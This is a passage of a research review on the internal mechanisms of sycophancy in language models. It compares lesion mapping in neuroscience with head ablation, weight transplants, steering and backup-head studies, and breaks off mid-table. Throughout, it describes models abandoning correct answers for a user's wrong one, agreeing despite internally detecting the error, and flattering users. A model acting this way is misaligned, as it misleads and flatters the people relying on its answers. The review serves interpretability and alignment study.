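Combining many lesions into one map can also mislead researchers. In lesion network mapping, which dates from 2015, researchers take the locations of brain damage in patients with the same condition and look for a network that connects them. They do this using a connectome, a map of connections built from healthy people. More than 200 papers have used the method, and at least seven clinical trials are under way, according to Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*.

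In January 2026, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that lesion network mapping yields largely the same network for every condition. Their mathematical analysis suggested that this happens because all the maps draw on the same connectome.

A simplified example illustrates how this could happen. Treat the connectome as a table with one row of connection strings for each brain area, and treat a condition's map as the average of the rows for its damaged areas:

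map = (row₁ + row₂ + … + rowₙ) / n

Suppose one hub is connected to every area with a strength of 0.8, while other connections average 0.2. The hub then has a value of 0.8 in every condition's map, wherever the damage was. If the damage is scattered over many areas, the other values in each map also approach the same averages. Two unrelated conditions would then seem to share a network because their maps reflect the connectome more than the conditions.

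Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two leading users of the method, reanalysed their data and posted a preprint in reply in February. They argue that the critics left out a step that Siddiqi and Fox include in their own work, a statistical test of whether the map for one condition differs from the maps for others. With that step, they found results specific to each condition. Van den Heuvel doubts that extra testing can fix a method that takes every network from the same connectome.

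František Váša of King's College London thinks the critique raises real concerns about overlap but doesn't prove that the maps contain no specific information. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, has also found that maps for unrelated conditions converge, and suggests that the shared pattern may itself be interesting. Fox concedes that his group never published a clear guide to the analysis. As of April, the critics had not formally answered the reply.

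The same problem can occur in a language model. In multiple-choice tests, the model expresses every behaviour by answering with a letter, so the late heads that retrieve the letter will matter for all of them. Two behaviours with different training histories would then appear to share a circuit. The label-swapped comparison used by Chen, Ying and colleagues guards against this. Without such a comparison, a list of heads that several behaviours share is not evidence of a common cause.

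### Tests that separate a source from a pathway

These experiments suggest six tests for a site in a language model. In the table, a site is the "source" if it turns the user's remark into a preference for the user's answer, using weights that training changed there. It is a final common pathway, in Sherrington's sense, if it receives a preference formed elsewhere. Only the last test addresses the training signal, because that signal lies outside the model.

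| Test | Source | Final common pathway | Permissive part | One of several routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the site | Caving stops | Caving stops | Caving stops at first | Little change, or a partial drop |
| Stimulate the site | Caving appears | Caving appears | No particular answer appears | Caving appears |
| Cut a second site as well | Little further change | Little further change | Little further change | A drop much larger than the two single drops combined |
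| Cut the site and wait, without practice | Caving stays away | Caving stays away | Caving returns as the rest of the system adjusts | Caving returns if another route takes over |
| Record upstream while the site is silent | The remark is there, but no preference | The preference is there | The preference is present in other parts | The preference is there and also on another route |
| Continue training after the cut, with and without the original teaching signal | Caving returns only with the signal, and the model must form the preference again | Caving returns only with the signal, through a new route if one can form | Caving returns either way | With the signal the other route grows stronger; without it, that route keeps what it had or fades |

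The first two tests, which account for most of the evidence on sycophancy so far, give the same results whether a site is the source of the behaviour or a final common pathway. Recording upstream of the site is the most direct way to tell the two apart. In the worked example, the ten cues would still be present after s was ablated. If the model represented the user's remark as a bare statement before the site and as a preference only from the site onward, the site would be a better candidate for the source.

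The columns describe pure cases, and a real site can fit more than one. In Quintana and colleagues' experiment on mice, V1 was instructive, but other circuits could replace it. The second cut must target a plausible alternative route, because cutting a random second site would leave that route working and the result would look the same as for a source.

Each test also needs a comparison with an equal number of random sites and another with an unrelated behaviour. Experimenters should then end the intervention and measure again, because if the caving returns at once, the intervention only suppressed it.

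### Where the analogy fails

Brains adjust to damage without instruction. HVC, for example, recovered within days because its neurons regulate their own activity. A frozen model has no such process, so its answers after a developer ablates a head will not change with time, and the fourth test needs a substitute.

One substitute is to compare the two kinds of ablation, setting a head's output to zero and replacing it with the head's average output. Suppose a later component passes on the user's opinion only when its input exceeds 2, and a certain head always supplies about 3, whatever the prompt. Setting the head to zero stops the caving, so an experimenter could mistake the head for a carrier of the opinion. But the caving continues when the output is replaced with its average of 3, which contains no information about this user's remark. This shows that the head is permissive. In effect,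 the average immediately supplies the steady input that HVC had to learn to do without. If both replacements stop the caving, the head is more likely to carry something about the prompt.

Some compensation can still happen in a frozen model within a single run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when another head is ablated, rather like the quiet CA1 cells that became active when Trouche and colleagues silenced the tagged ones. But backup heads can only use weights that training has already set.

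Experimenters can also intervene more precisely in a language model than in a brain. When Otchy and colleagues lesioned Nif while recording from HVC, they destroyed enough of it in only four of eleven birds. Lesions can also sever nerve fibres that merely pass through an area. With a language model, an experimenter can copy the network, remove exactly one head and run both copies on the same prompt. Removing pairs of heads is also easier than making double lesions because it needs no surgery, although the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs. As Huang points out, though, removing a head precisely can still disturb later layers.

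Recording upstream also works differently in brains and language models. Damage to V1 killed many neurons in the thalamus, which sends signals to V1. In a language model, ablating a head in layer 20 leaves layers 1 to 19 unchanged while the model chooses its next token, so the experimenter only has to find out whether the upstream activity contains a preference or just the user's remark. After that, each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the upstream activity can change too.

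Animals also learn during the experiments. Slonina and colleagues point out that rewarding correct responses while a brain area is silenced can train the animal to use other pathways. Experimenters can reward these trials at random, but an animal that notices the cooling or light used to silence the area may still change its strategy. A language model with frozen weights does not learn new pathways from repeated testing.

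The last test is also much better controlled in a language model than in an animal, because both training runs can start from identical copies of the ablated model, whereas no two birds or mice start in the same state.

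## Whether preference training built the pathway or uses one already there

If preference training created the heads through which a model caves, the base model should lack them, and restoring the base model's weights should remove the caving. If training only made more use of heads that pretraining had formed, those heads should already work in the base model. Anyone can test this on open model families with a released version from each stage of training. Much of the evidence comes from two 2026 papers by largely the same group, and the second revises the conclusion of the first.

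### Base models in chat format and in plain text

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) compared the base and chat versions of five open models on multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as the user's suggestion or a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B caved to the cue on 11 prompts and kept its correct answer on 3,162. The chat version caved on 5,953 and kept its answer on 6,733. Three other model families showed a similar gap. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model with released versions from every stage of training, the caving rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% at supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues concluded that training after pretraining largely shapes the susceptibility.

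The exception was Qwen-2.5-7B, whose base version caved more often than its chat version. Its developers had used earlier chat models to filter the pretraining text and to write some of it, which may have contributed.

The October paper, *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found a problem with this comparison. In July the base models had received their prompts in chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. Base models are not trained to answer in that format. When Gupta and colleagues tested six families, four of the base models answered only 11% to 16% of the plain questions correctly in chat format, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Where a model gets the plain question wrong, it has no correct answer to abandon. Its few correct answers may also be luck, because a model that favours one letter whatever the prompt contains is sometimes right and never switches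 to the user's answer.

Both versions can read plain text, so the group repeated the test without the chat markers. The table shows how often each version caved on questions that both answered correctly without the cue.

| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, chat version | Chat format, base | Chat format, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
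| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

In the plain-text format, training after pretraining reduced caving in four of the six models by more than chance would explain. Only OLMo-2 caved more after training, and that increase was no longer significant when the group graded the text the models wrote instead of using the scores of the answer letters. The chat-format results rest on as few as 31 questions per model, because the base models answered so few correctly.

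Base models therefore give in to cues without any preference training. Post-training made some of them do so in a format where they had previously failed to answer, so testing only that format makes it look as if post-training greatly increased the behaviour.

### The same heads for four kinds of cue

Gupta and colleagues found the eight heads whose resetting undid most of the caving in three models by measuring how many changed answers each head reversed alone, then patching the best eight together on other cases. To check that these were not a mixture of heads that each respond to only one kind of cue, they ranked the heads using three kinds of cue and tested the top eight on the fourth. This reversed 81% to 98% of the changed answers in Llama-3.1-8B and 60% to 75% in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1% to 6% for random heads. In Gemma-2-2B, seven heads reversed 80% of the changes, but the group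 tested only the user's suggestion. In Qwen-2.5-14B, eight heads reversed 44% and sixteen reversed 58%, so the effect there is spread across more heads.

The group divides the heads into readers, which attend mostly to the letter of the suggested option, and writers, which attend mostly elsewhere but reverse many answers when patched. They tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2B. Patching three early readers reversed 17 of 76 changed answers, but only one when the writers' outputs were frozen at their values from the caving run. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed ten answers, but only three when the writers were frozen. So the writers pass on more than the readers' signal, which weakens the claim of a dedicated chain from readers to writers. But this is what one would expect if many influences on the answer passed through the writers.

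A possible mechanism for such an exit comes from *HOW LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026), in which a persuasive passage was placed before a factual question. In Llama-3, head 24 in layer 17 had the strongest effect. The same head is the main writer that Gupta and colleagues found in Llama-3.1. It copies whichever option it attends to. Its effect on the last position fell into one of four clusters, one for each answer letter, and a successful passage moved it directly from one cluster to another. On this account, persuasion changes which option the head attends to, and the head copies that option as before.

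The July paper found that different cues act along different directions. In Llama, the directions for a user's suggestion and for a fake earlier answer were slightly opposed (a cosine of −0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). But this is compatible with the patching result, because patching replaces a head's whole output, whatever its direction, so one small set of heads can carry several signals. The directions are also partly interchangeable. Steering against a cue's own direction restored 29.2% of the lost answers in Llama, steering against another cue's direction restored 21.9%, and steering against a random direction restored 0.8%.

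### Putting the base model's weights back

A head's output depends on its own weights and on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Patching the output replaces the effect of both, so Gupta and colleagues copied weights from one version of the model into the other to separate them.

They copied the query and output weights of three reader heads and three writer heads from the Llama-3.1-8B base into Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning. If training had built the caving into those weights, the caving rate should have dropped, but it went from 80% to 81–82%. In Gemma-2-2B, the same swap left the rate at 95–99% on questions where it started at 100%. Copying the base weights that determine what the heads retrieve also made no difference in Tülu.

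A result of no change is informative only if copying weights can change caving at all. The group checked this in the opposite direction, by moving weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model:

| Llama-3.1-8B base with weights from the fine-tuned model | Caving | Correct without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 3% |
| Multi-layer perceptrons of the first two layers | 57% | 22% |
| All of the first twelve layers | 90% | 72% |
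| The fine-tuned model itself, for comparison | 80% | 74% |

A model with fine-tuned weights in layers 0 to 11 and base weights above them caves as much as the fine-tuned model. The six heads are in layers 15 to 20, so this hybrid model uses them as pretraining left them. The transferred weights also taught the model to answer in chat format, so the experiment can't show which early weights matter for caving in particular. They also cover 12 of the model's 32 layers, which is far from a small site.

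A transplanted head still receives its input from the other model's layers, so the test shows only that the copied weights do not contain the difference. Training may have changed other weights in the same heads without affecting caving, or made changes that work only in combination with changes elsewhere. The group claims only that post-training did not build the circuit they identified.

### Two hundred examples with no cue in them

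If the heads already exist, something in post-training must make the model use them in chat format. The usual explanation is the reward for agreement. Gupta and colleagues tested whether that reward is needed by fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary demonstrations of an assistant answering a user, none of which contained a cue. The training took 50 steps and used low-rank adapters, which are small added matrices that adjust the existing weights.

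On 400 questions where Llama's chat version caves, the tuned models gave the suggested wrong answer 86% to 94% of the time. Tülu's fully fine-tuned version, trained on 939,000 examples, did so 80% of the time. Patching the eight heads found in Llama's chat version undid 54% to 73% of the tuned models' changed answers, while patching random heads undid at most 3%, so the new caving ran largely through the same eight heads. Tuning on just 200 examples of computer code also raised caving to between 81% and 91%, but the eight heads then accounted for only 37% to 58% of the changed answers.

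The small runs produced weaker models, which makes these rates look somewhat worse than they are. Without a cue, the models tuned on 200 general examples answered 48% to 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 73% for the fully fine-tuned version. A model probably follows a cue more often on questions it can't answer correctly without one. But on questions chosen without regard to any model's answers, the cue shifted the tuned model's answers about as much as the fully fine-tuned model's.

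Training was not strictly necessary. Placing eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question raised the base model's rate of giving the suggested answer from 22% to 69%, with no change to its weights. The effect depended on the markers for user and assistant. On 41 prompts that the model got right either way, it caved on 46% with the markers and on none when the same eight exchanges were written as plain questions and answers. In Gemma-2-2B the rates were 17% and 0%. Adding a single direction to the base model's activations at layer 12 had a similar effect. This direction, the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations, produced a caving rate of 87%, compared with 18% for a random direction and 78% for the fine-tuned model.

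These experiments isolate the content of the demonstrations. A model can learn to give in to users in conversation as a by-product of learning to be an assistant, even though no example rewards giving up a correct answer. Every demonstration might weakly encourage this by teaching the model to act on what the user has written. That explanation is reasonable for general conversations but strained for code, and in either case the cause is different from raters liking to hear that they are right.

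### The stage that rewards only verified answers

Tülu 3 and OLMo-2 both go through direct preference optimization and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The second stage rewards answers that pass a check, so people's preference for agreement does not affect the reward. Gupta and colleagues compared the models before and after this stage.

They measured susceptibility, the rise in the probability of the suggested wrong option when the cue is present. If the model gives B a probability of 10% on the plain question and 45% after "I think the answer is B", its susceptibility is 0.35. Unlike the caving rate, this measure includes shifts too small to change the answer. They counted only questions that both versions answered correctly without the cue.

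| Model | Tests | Change in susceptibility after the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | 4 | +0.045 to +0.075 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 4 | +0.036 to +0.116 |
| OLMo-2, 13B | 2 | +0.009 and +0.015 |
| OLMo-2, 32B | 2 | +0.031 and +0.036 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 1 | −0.001 |

Susceptibility rose in 12 of the 13 tests, and 11 of the increases remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The models did not become reliably less confident on the plain questions, so growing doubt alone doesn't explain the rise. The result for the 70B model is weak evidence, because the last stage changed its weights 45 times less than it changed the 8B model's.

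The increases are consistent but small, and the choice of training recipe matters more. Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained separately but from the same base model, has a susceptibility 0.15 to 0.16 lower than Tülu's final version.

The tests above read the answer from the first letter, before the model has done any reasoning. A further experiment in the same paper also let the model reason first. On arithmetic problems with the cue "I think the answer is X", the last stage raised the rate at which Tülu caved from 79% to 90% when it had to answer at once, but lowered it from 19% to 1% when it could reason first. On knowledge questions, reasoning helped much less and the stages hardly differed (63% before, 65% after). An automatic parser misread some of the final answers, but an increase measured only on immediate answers is still a poor guide to how such a model behaves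 when it works a problem out.

Verified rewards may also give a model some incentive to defer to the user. They include rewards for following instructions, which might teach the model to give the user's words more weight. The comparison between checkpoints can't separate the two.

### Exchanging attention between two stages

To find out where the last stage made its difference, Gupta and colleagues ran the same prompt through the versions before and after it and exchanged their attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much each head takes from each position. They did this in the six layers just below the first reader, layers 10 to 15 in Tülu-8B and 12 to 17 in OLMo-2-7B. Every other step used the receiving model's own weights. The measure is

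M = (S swapped − S own) / (S donor − S own)

where S is susceptibility, "own" is the receiving model without the exchange and "donor" is the model that supplies the patterns. With made-up numbers, if the earlier version has 0.40, the later one 0.46, and the earlier one with the later one's attention 0.44, then M = 0.04/0.06, or about 0.67.

For suggested answers, M was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions in Tülu, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo-2. The models kept their correct answers on questions without a cue. The exchange also worked for kinds of cue that were not used to choose the heads, with M between 0.48 and 0.78 in the three cases where the stages differed measurably.

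The exchange separates where the heads attend from what they pass on. It does not locate the weights that training changed, because an attention pattern in layer 12 already reflects everything that layers 0 to 11 wrote. Exchanging only the queries, which encode the kind of information a position attends to, moved about half of the difference in each model. Queries are also computed from the residual stream, so part of the change may originate in earlier layers.

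The first round of controls failed in Tülu. The group had required in advance that the six layers move more than twice as much of the difference as any random set, but random sets that included layer 17, where the main writer sits, moved 63% to 74% of it. The group then ran 20 new random sets per model that excluded the writer's and readers' layers, and none moved as much as 30%. That supports a region larger than the six layers, but the group identified the role of layer 17 only after seeing the first results, on the same questions. There were 57 questions for Tülu and 54 for OLMo-2, and the exact value of M is uncertain because it divides by a small difference between the stages.

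### How far the eight heads reach

Nearly all of these results concern multiple-choice letters. On open questions where the user states a mistaken belief, patching the heads recovered 15.6% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2B, against at most 7.1% for random sets. In Llama-3.1-8B it recovered 4 of 56, one more than the best random set. Patching had a larger effect when a user objected to a correct answer in a second turn. It undid 75% of the retreats in Gemma and 44% in Llama, and the whole Llama effect came from the writers. This is consistent with the separate route that Llama seems to have for objections that name no alternative.

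Gupta and colleagues list thirteen rules that they set in advance and did not meet, including a threshold of 50% for Llama in that two-turn test and the first Tülu controls. Several of the others concern side questions, such as whether confidence and caving are related in the same way in commercial models. They recorded the rules in their own project log, which has no outside timestamps. Publishing the list makes the work easier to trust, and the list shows that the general pattern held more often than the specific predictions did.

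The heads also carry useful hints. In Gemma-2-2B, cutting their attention to the cue by 90% removed 75% of the added caving and 76% of the accuracy that a correct suggestion adds. In a smaller test on Llama, the figures were 85% and 60%.

### Heads that register the error

Other heads seem to reduce sycophancy. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Manav Pandey asked models "I believe the answer to this question is X. Am I correct?", with a right or a wrong X, and ranked heads by how much their output differed between the two. He then ranked them again using plain true-or-false statements about other facts. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads appeared on both lists, and across twelve models the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%. These heads appear to detect false claims, whether or not a user believes them.

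Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, which register errors and so work against agreeing, raised agreement with users' wrong answers from 28% to 81%. Accuracy on true-or-false statements stayed at about 70%. Silencing the heads that carry a user's opinion lowers agreement, since the model then loses its reason to agree.

In a made-up model, the user's opinion adds 2 to the logit for agreeing and the error signal subtracts 3, so the logit is −1 and the model agrees 27% of the time. Removing the error signal raises the logit to 2 and agreement to 88%, while removing the opinion's contribution lowers them to −3 and 5%. An experimenter could therefore change agreement greatly at either place, but only removing the opinion's contribution reduces sycophancy. Training could also reduce agreement by strengthening the error signal or by weakening the opinion's effect, and both sets of heads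 would still be there afterwards.

The shared heads do not act as a brake on agreement in every model. Silencing them in Qwen3-8B lowered agreement from 100% to 39%. The model's accuracy on true-or-false statements was 50% before and after, no better than guessing, so that test could not show whether any knowledge survived. Restoring two heads in an otherwise silenced Gemma-2-2B brought back the model's normal rate of agreement, which a pure brake could not do. These heads may carry a signal about the claim that later layers can use to agree or disagree.

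Pandey also followed the heads through changes in training. Between Llama 3.1 and 3.3 at 70B, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 went from 57 to 51. Removing the direction that marks a user as wrong raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and by 27 points in the newer one. Pandey takes this as a sign that training hid the mechanism without removing it. The results support only part of that, because without the direction the older model agrees about 50% of the time and the newer one about 30%, so something besides this signal must have changed.

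In a more controlled test, he trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B with 1,000 preference pairs that favoured correcting a mistaken user and agreeing with a correct one. Agreement with wrong answers fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. A classifier trained to detect the user's error could still recognize false statements almost as well as before (0.836 against 0.844 in Mistral, where 0.5 is chance). Its score also barely moved in control copies trained on the same prompts with the preferred answer assigned at random. Preference training therefore changed the behaviour a great deal while the error signal stayed readable, though the fall in sycophancy may not extend far beyond the one sentence pattern used in both training and testing. Preference training can also increase sycophancy. Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B that its developers trained with direct preference optimization,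 agreed with wrong answers 3.6 times as often as its predecessor, yet its two head rankings matched each other about as closely as Mistral's (a correlation of 0.85 in both models).

The heads' influence is harder to establish in large models. In the 70B Llama models, putting the shared heads' outputs from a run with a correct user into a run with a mistaken one recovered about 13% of the difference between the runs, while random heads recovered almost none. But replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had no more effect than replacing those of random heads, whereas in Mistral-7B both tests gave a clear effect. Pandey concludes that in the largest models the heads are sufficient but not necessary, because other components can do the same work. "Sufficient" overstates the 13% result, which shows that these heads have an influence of their own, not that they produce the behaviour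 alone.

He also found that the two rankings shared 7 of their top 15 heads in an untuned base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, far more than expected by chance. So the heads that oppose sycophancy also seem to predate preference training, though one small model from a family with unusual base versions is weak evidence for that.

### Consequences for the three views

Some base models, prompted in plain text, cave on half or more of the questions they can answer, and some fine-tuned models cave less than the base models they came from. Neither finding fits the superficial view, which holds that preference training added caving to a model with the right answers. Undoing preference training in the fine-tuned models would not remove the caving. The view is still partly right, because the caving that post-training added in chat format was easy to add. Fifty training steps were enough, and one direction at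 one layer imitated the effect. Reversing the change without loss may be harder, because the heads that pass on a mistaken hint also pass on a correct one.

The evidence gives more support to the idea of a final common pathway. Four kinds of cue use the same heads in several models, and fine-tuning on conversations or on code works through heads that were already there, as one would expect if training strengthens existing routes. But this view needs a broader account of where sycophancy comes from. Reward models that favour agreement may add to it, but models also cave more after generic demonstrations and after a stage that rewards only verified answers, so human approval can't be its only source. The account also has to include pretraining, where copying an answer from earlier in a text is often the best prediction, and side effects of training for something else.

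This also makes the view harder to test. On this view, once the pathway is cut, caving should not come back if the training signal no longer favours agreement. An experimenter can't create that condition just by leaving out the preference ratings, because 200 examples of code may be enough to bring caving back.

The weight copies give the clearest evidence that being able to control caving from a few heads does not show where training changed the model. Resetting the heads' outputs removes most of the caving, but resetting their query and output weights removes almost none. The heads still cause the caving within a single run of the finished model, but most of what training changed lies elsewhere. A developer who wanted to reverse the training would therefore be wrong to look in the heads where patching works best. In Llama, the relevant changes seem to lie at least partly in the first twelve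 layers, which determine what the later heads receive.

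## What remains after the pathway is cut: other routes and further training

Cutting the attention heads that carry caving does not remove any other routes to it in the finished model or change what further training would teach the model. Such routes matter in every model people use, but the effects of further training matter only if the model is trained again.

### Cutting agreement may leave flattery

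Llama has partly separate heads for responding to a user who only asks "Are you sure?". A larger question is whether agreeing with a false claim and flattering the user depend on the same mechanism. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model can tell this user that the answer is 5, that the user is brilliant, or both. The paper also considers genuine agreement, which means endorsing a true claim.

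One study used arithmetic problems and simple facts, keeping only questions that the model answers correctly on its own. For false agreement, genuine agreement and praise, it computed a direction as the difference between the average activations with and without the behaviour. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for false and genuine agreement were almost identical (a cosine of about 0.99), but by layer 25 they were nearly unrelated (0.07). The praise direction was very different from both at every layer. A cut in the early layers aimed at false agreement would therefore probably damage genuine agreement too, because the model doesn't yet represent them separately.

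The team then steered along each direction and measured how often each behaviour appeared. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction added | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | False agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | False agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
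| Llama-3.1-8B | False agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

These experiments increased false agreement and praise, but they could hardly have reduced false agreement, because the models showed almost none of it on questions they could answer. The results show that an experimenter can add one behaviour without the other. The claim that cutting one leaves the other depends on a further check, in which the team removed from each activation the part that lay along one behaviour's directions. A detector for false agreement dropped to chance when they removed the false-agreement directions and was unaffected when they removed the praise directions. However, the team ran the detector on responses that already contained the praise or the false answer. The check shows that information about one behaviour survives the removal of the other, but the team did not test whether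 a model that both agrees and flatters would still flatter after its agreement was cut.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" with a single direction. A direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with each behaviour in the mixture. Suppose one coordinate of the activations stands for false agreement and another for praise, and a developer's mixed direction points equally along both. A response that shows both behaviours has the activation (1, 1), and removing the mixed direction leaves (0, 0). A response that shows only false agreement has the activation (1, 0), and removing the same direction leaves (0.5, −0.5), so half of the agreement remains. A developer who tested only responses that show both behaviours would believe the intervention had removed both completely.

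These results narrow the superficial view, since removing one form of sycophancy would not make a model free of it. The common-pathway view can still hold for each form separately, and it predicts the kind of convergence seen in early layers, where true and false claims share an agreement signal. On the view that control does not show location, most of these results establish only control, because they come from steering.

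### Ten heads and a small share of the effect

*Gotta Catch them all*, which found a compact signal that was not a bottleneck, also looked for the attention heads that produce it. The study gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations that put someone under social pressure, such as a respected physician praising a patient who has unspoken doubts about her treatment. A system prompt told the model to respond as one of four personas: a person who seeks harmony, one who flatters to win approval, one who yields to avoid conflict, or one who is balanced and honest. In the physician example, the three sycophantic personas accepted the praise and played down the doubts, while the honest one thanked the physician and raised the questions.

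The replies of the sycophantic personas are hard to tell apart. An AI judge choosing among five personas, including one told to resist sycophancy, was right 57.8% of the time. But a simple classifier using the model's internal activations perfectly separated the three sycophantic modes (harmony-seeking, flattery and conflict avoidance) from layer 14 onward. The experimenters also silenced each of 96 heads in six layers and measured the shift in next-token probabilities. For 26 heads, the shift was more than 1.5 times as large in the harmony-seeking mode as in the other two. No head was selective for flattery or conflict avoidance, and both used heads shared by all three modes.

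In the harmony-seeking mode, silencing the ten strongest heads together produced a shift 4.4% as large as zeroing a layer's whole output did. The figure was 1.6% in the flattering mode and 1.7% in the conflict-avoidant mode. The computation may be widely distributed, as *Gotta Catch them all* concludes, but these percentages are a poor measure of that. Zeroing a layer's output disturbs grammar, topic and everything else the layer contributes, so heads that account for a small share of the total shift could still account for a large share of the part related to sycophancy. The experimenters also measured changes in the next token's probabilities, and did not test whether silencing these heads made the replies less agreeable.

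Some pairs of heads seem to offer evidence of backup routes. In layer 22, silencing heads 9 and 3 separately produced shifts that add up to 0.018, and silencing both produced 0.032. For heads 10 and 11 the separate shifts add up to 0.019, but the joint shift was only 0.004. *Gotta Catch them all* interprets the first pair as cooperating and the second as substitutes for each other. The arithmetic allows a simpler interpretation. For small changes, this measure of shift grows with the square of the change in the logits:

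shift ≈ c · d²

Suppose two heads each change the logits by d in the same direction, with no interaction. Silencing them separately gives shifts that sum to 2c·d², while silencing both gives c·(2d)² = 4c·d², which is twice as much. If they push in opposite directions, silencing both gives zero. The heads in the first pair could therefore be pushing independently in the same direction, and those in the second could be partly cancelling each other. Heads that can substitute for each other would show the opposite of the second pair's pattern, with little change when either is silenced alone and a large change when both are.

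The idea of other routes fits the results for the compact directions better. Adding these directions could produce a mode, but removing them hardly prevented it. The experimenters removed them in one layer at a time and only at the last position of the text, so later heads could still read the instruction to seek harmony from the prompt. The largest Llama models show a similar pattern for false claims, with heads that are sufficient for part of the effect but not necessary for it.

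Gemma-2-9B is also one of the models in which intervening on eight heads undid most of the caving when a prompt named a wrong option. The same network can thus depend on a few heads when it caves to a stated answer, even though no one has found a similarly small set for accommodating people in conversation. However, the conversational experiment covered only one model and induced sycophancy with a system prompt that assigns a role, which is an unusual cause. A classifier could still tell the modes apart with 96.7% accuracy when the situations alone induced them, without personas, but the head experiments used the personas.

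This is a problem for the superficial view, because silencing the ten heads would change little. It also doesn't support the common-pathway view in these modes. Many influences may use the shared heads, but they don't all have to. This most supports the third view, because the directions are easy to read and steer but don't mark a place that the behaviour depends on.

### Compensation within a single run

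A frozen model can also compensate for a cut within a single run, through backup heads. Thomas McGrath and others named this the Hydra effect in 2023, and Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied this self-repair further in 2024. *Gotta Catch them all* cites both to explain why no single head is necessary in its experiments.

This is possible because a later component computes its output from the residual stream, so its output can change when an earlier head's contribution is missing. In a made-up case, head A adds 2 to the logit for agreeing, and a later head B adds 1.5 only if A's contribution is absent.

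| State of the model | Logit for agreeing | Probability of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.0 | 88% |
| A silenced | 1.5 | 82% |
| A and B silenced | 0 | 50% |

An experimenter who silenced only A would see a drop of six points and might dismiss A as unimportant, although it supplied the entire push towards agreement in the intact model. The experimenter could avoid this mistake by also measuring what A writes to the residual stream. A weaker kind of repair occurs because models rescale the residual stream before a component reads it, so removing one large contribution can make the remaining ones count for slightly more.

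Chen, Ying and colleagues reduced sycophancy substantially by ablating a few early heads, so any backup routes for caving to a stated opinion did not undo the cut. A developer therefore doesn't have to assume that a model will compensate for every cut. The practical precaution is to ablate the likely backups along with the main heads and to test on prompts that weren't used to choose the heads.

Self-repair makes the common-pathway view harder to establish, because an influence does not have to pass through a head that has a working backup. It also extends the third view to negative results, since a head can be important even if ablating it has little effect. Self-repair is not evidence of training pressure, because the weights do not change.

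### How far the important heads move during training

The worked example of the ten cues shows how further training might replace a missing pathway, with bypass weights restoring most of the agreement in three steps. Everything else in that example stayed fixed, but in a real model the pathway may move even if nobody cuts it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, measured such movement in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during supervised fine-tuning. None of their 15 tasks involved sycophancy. They included arithmetic, sentiment, pronoun gender, reversing a list and factual claims. For each task the team looked for a circuit, the small set of components and connections that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on the task. They gave each connection a score I, the change in the output logits when the experimenter replaces the signal on that connection. The distance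 between the model before and after training is the sum, over all connections, of the changes in that score:

circuit distance = Σ |I before − I after|

They scaled the result so that tasks with large logits would not dominate. In a made-up circuit with three connections, the scores might be 0.6, 0.3 and 0 before training and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 afterwards. The distance is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1. The model may perform the task as well as before, but an experimenter using the old scores would cut the first connection, which now has little effect, and miss the third.

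The next table gives the distance for Mistral-7B in units of 0.00001. The model was trained on another task at the same time so that it would keep its other abilities.

| Task | Attention heads | Multi-layer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| Factual claims (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Factual relations (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 |
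| Pronoun gender | 0.89 | 0.95 |

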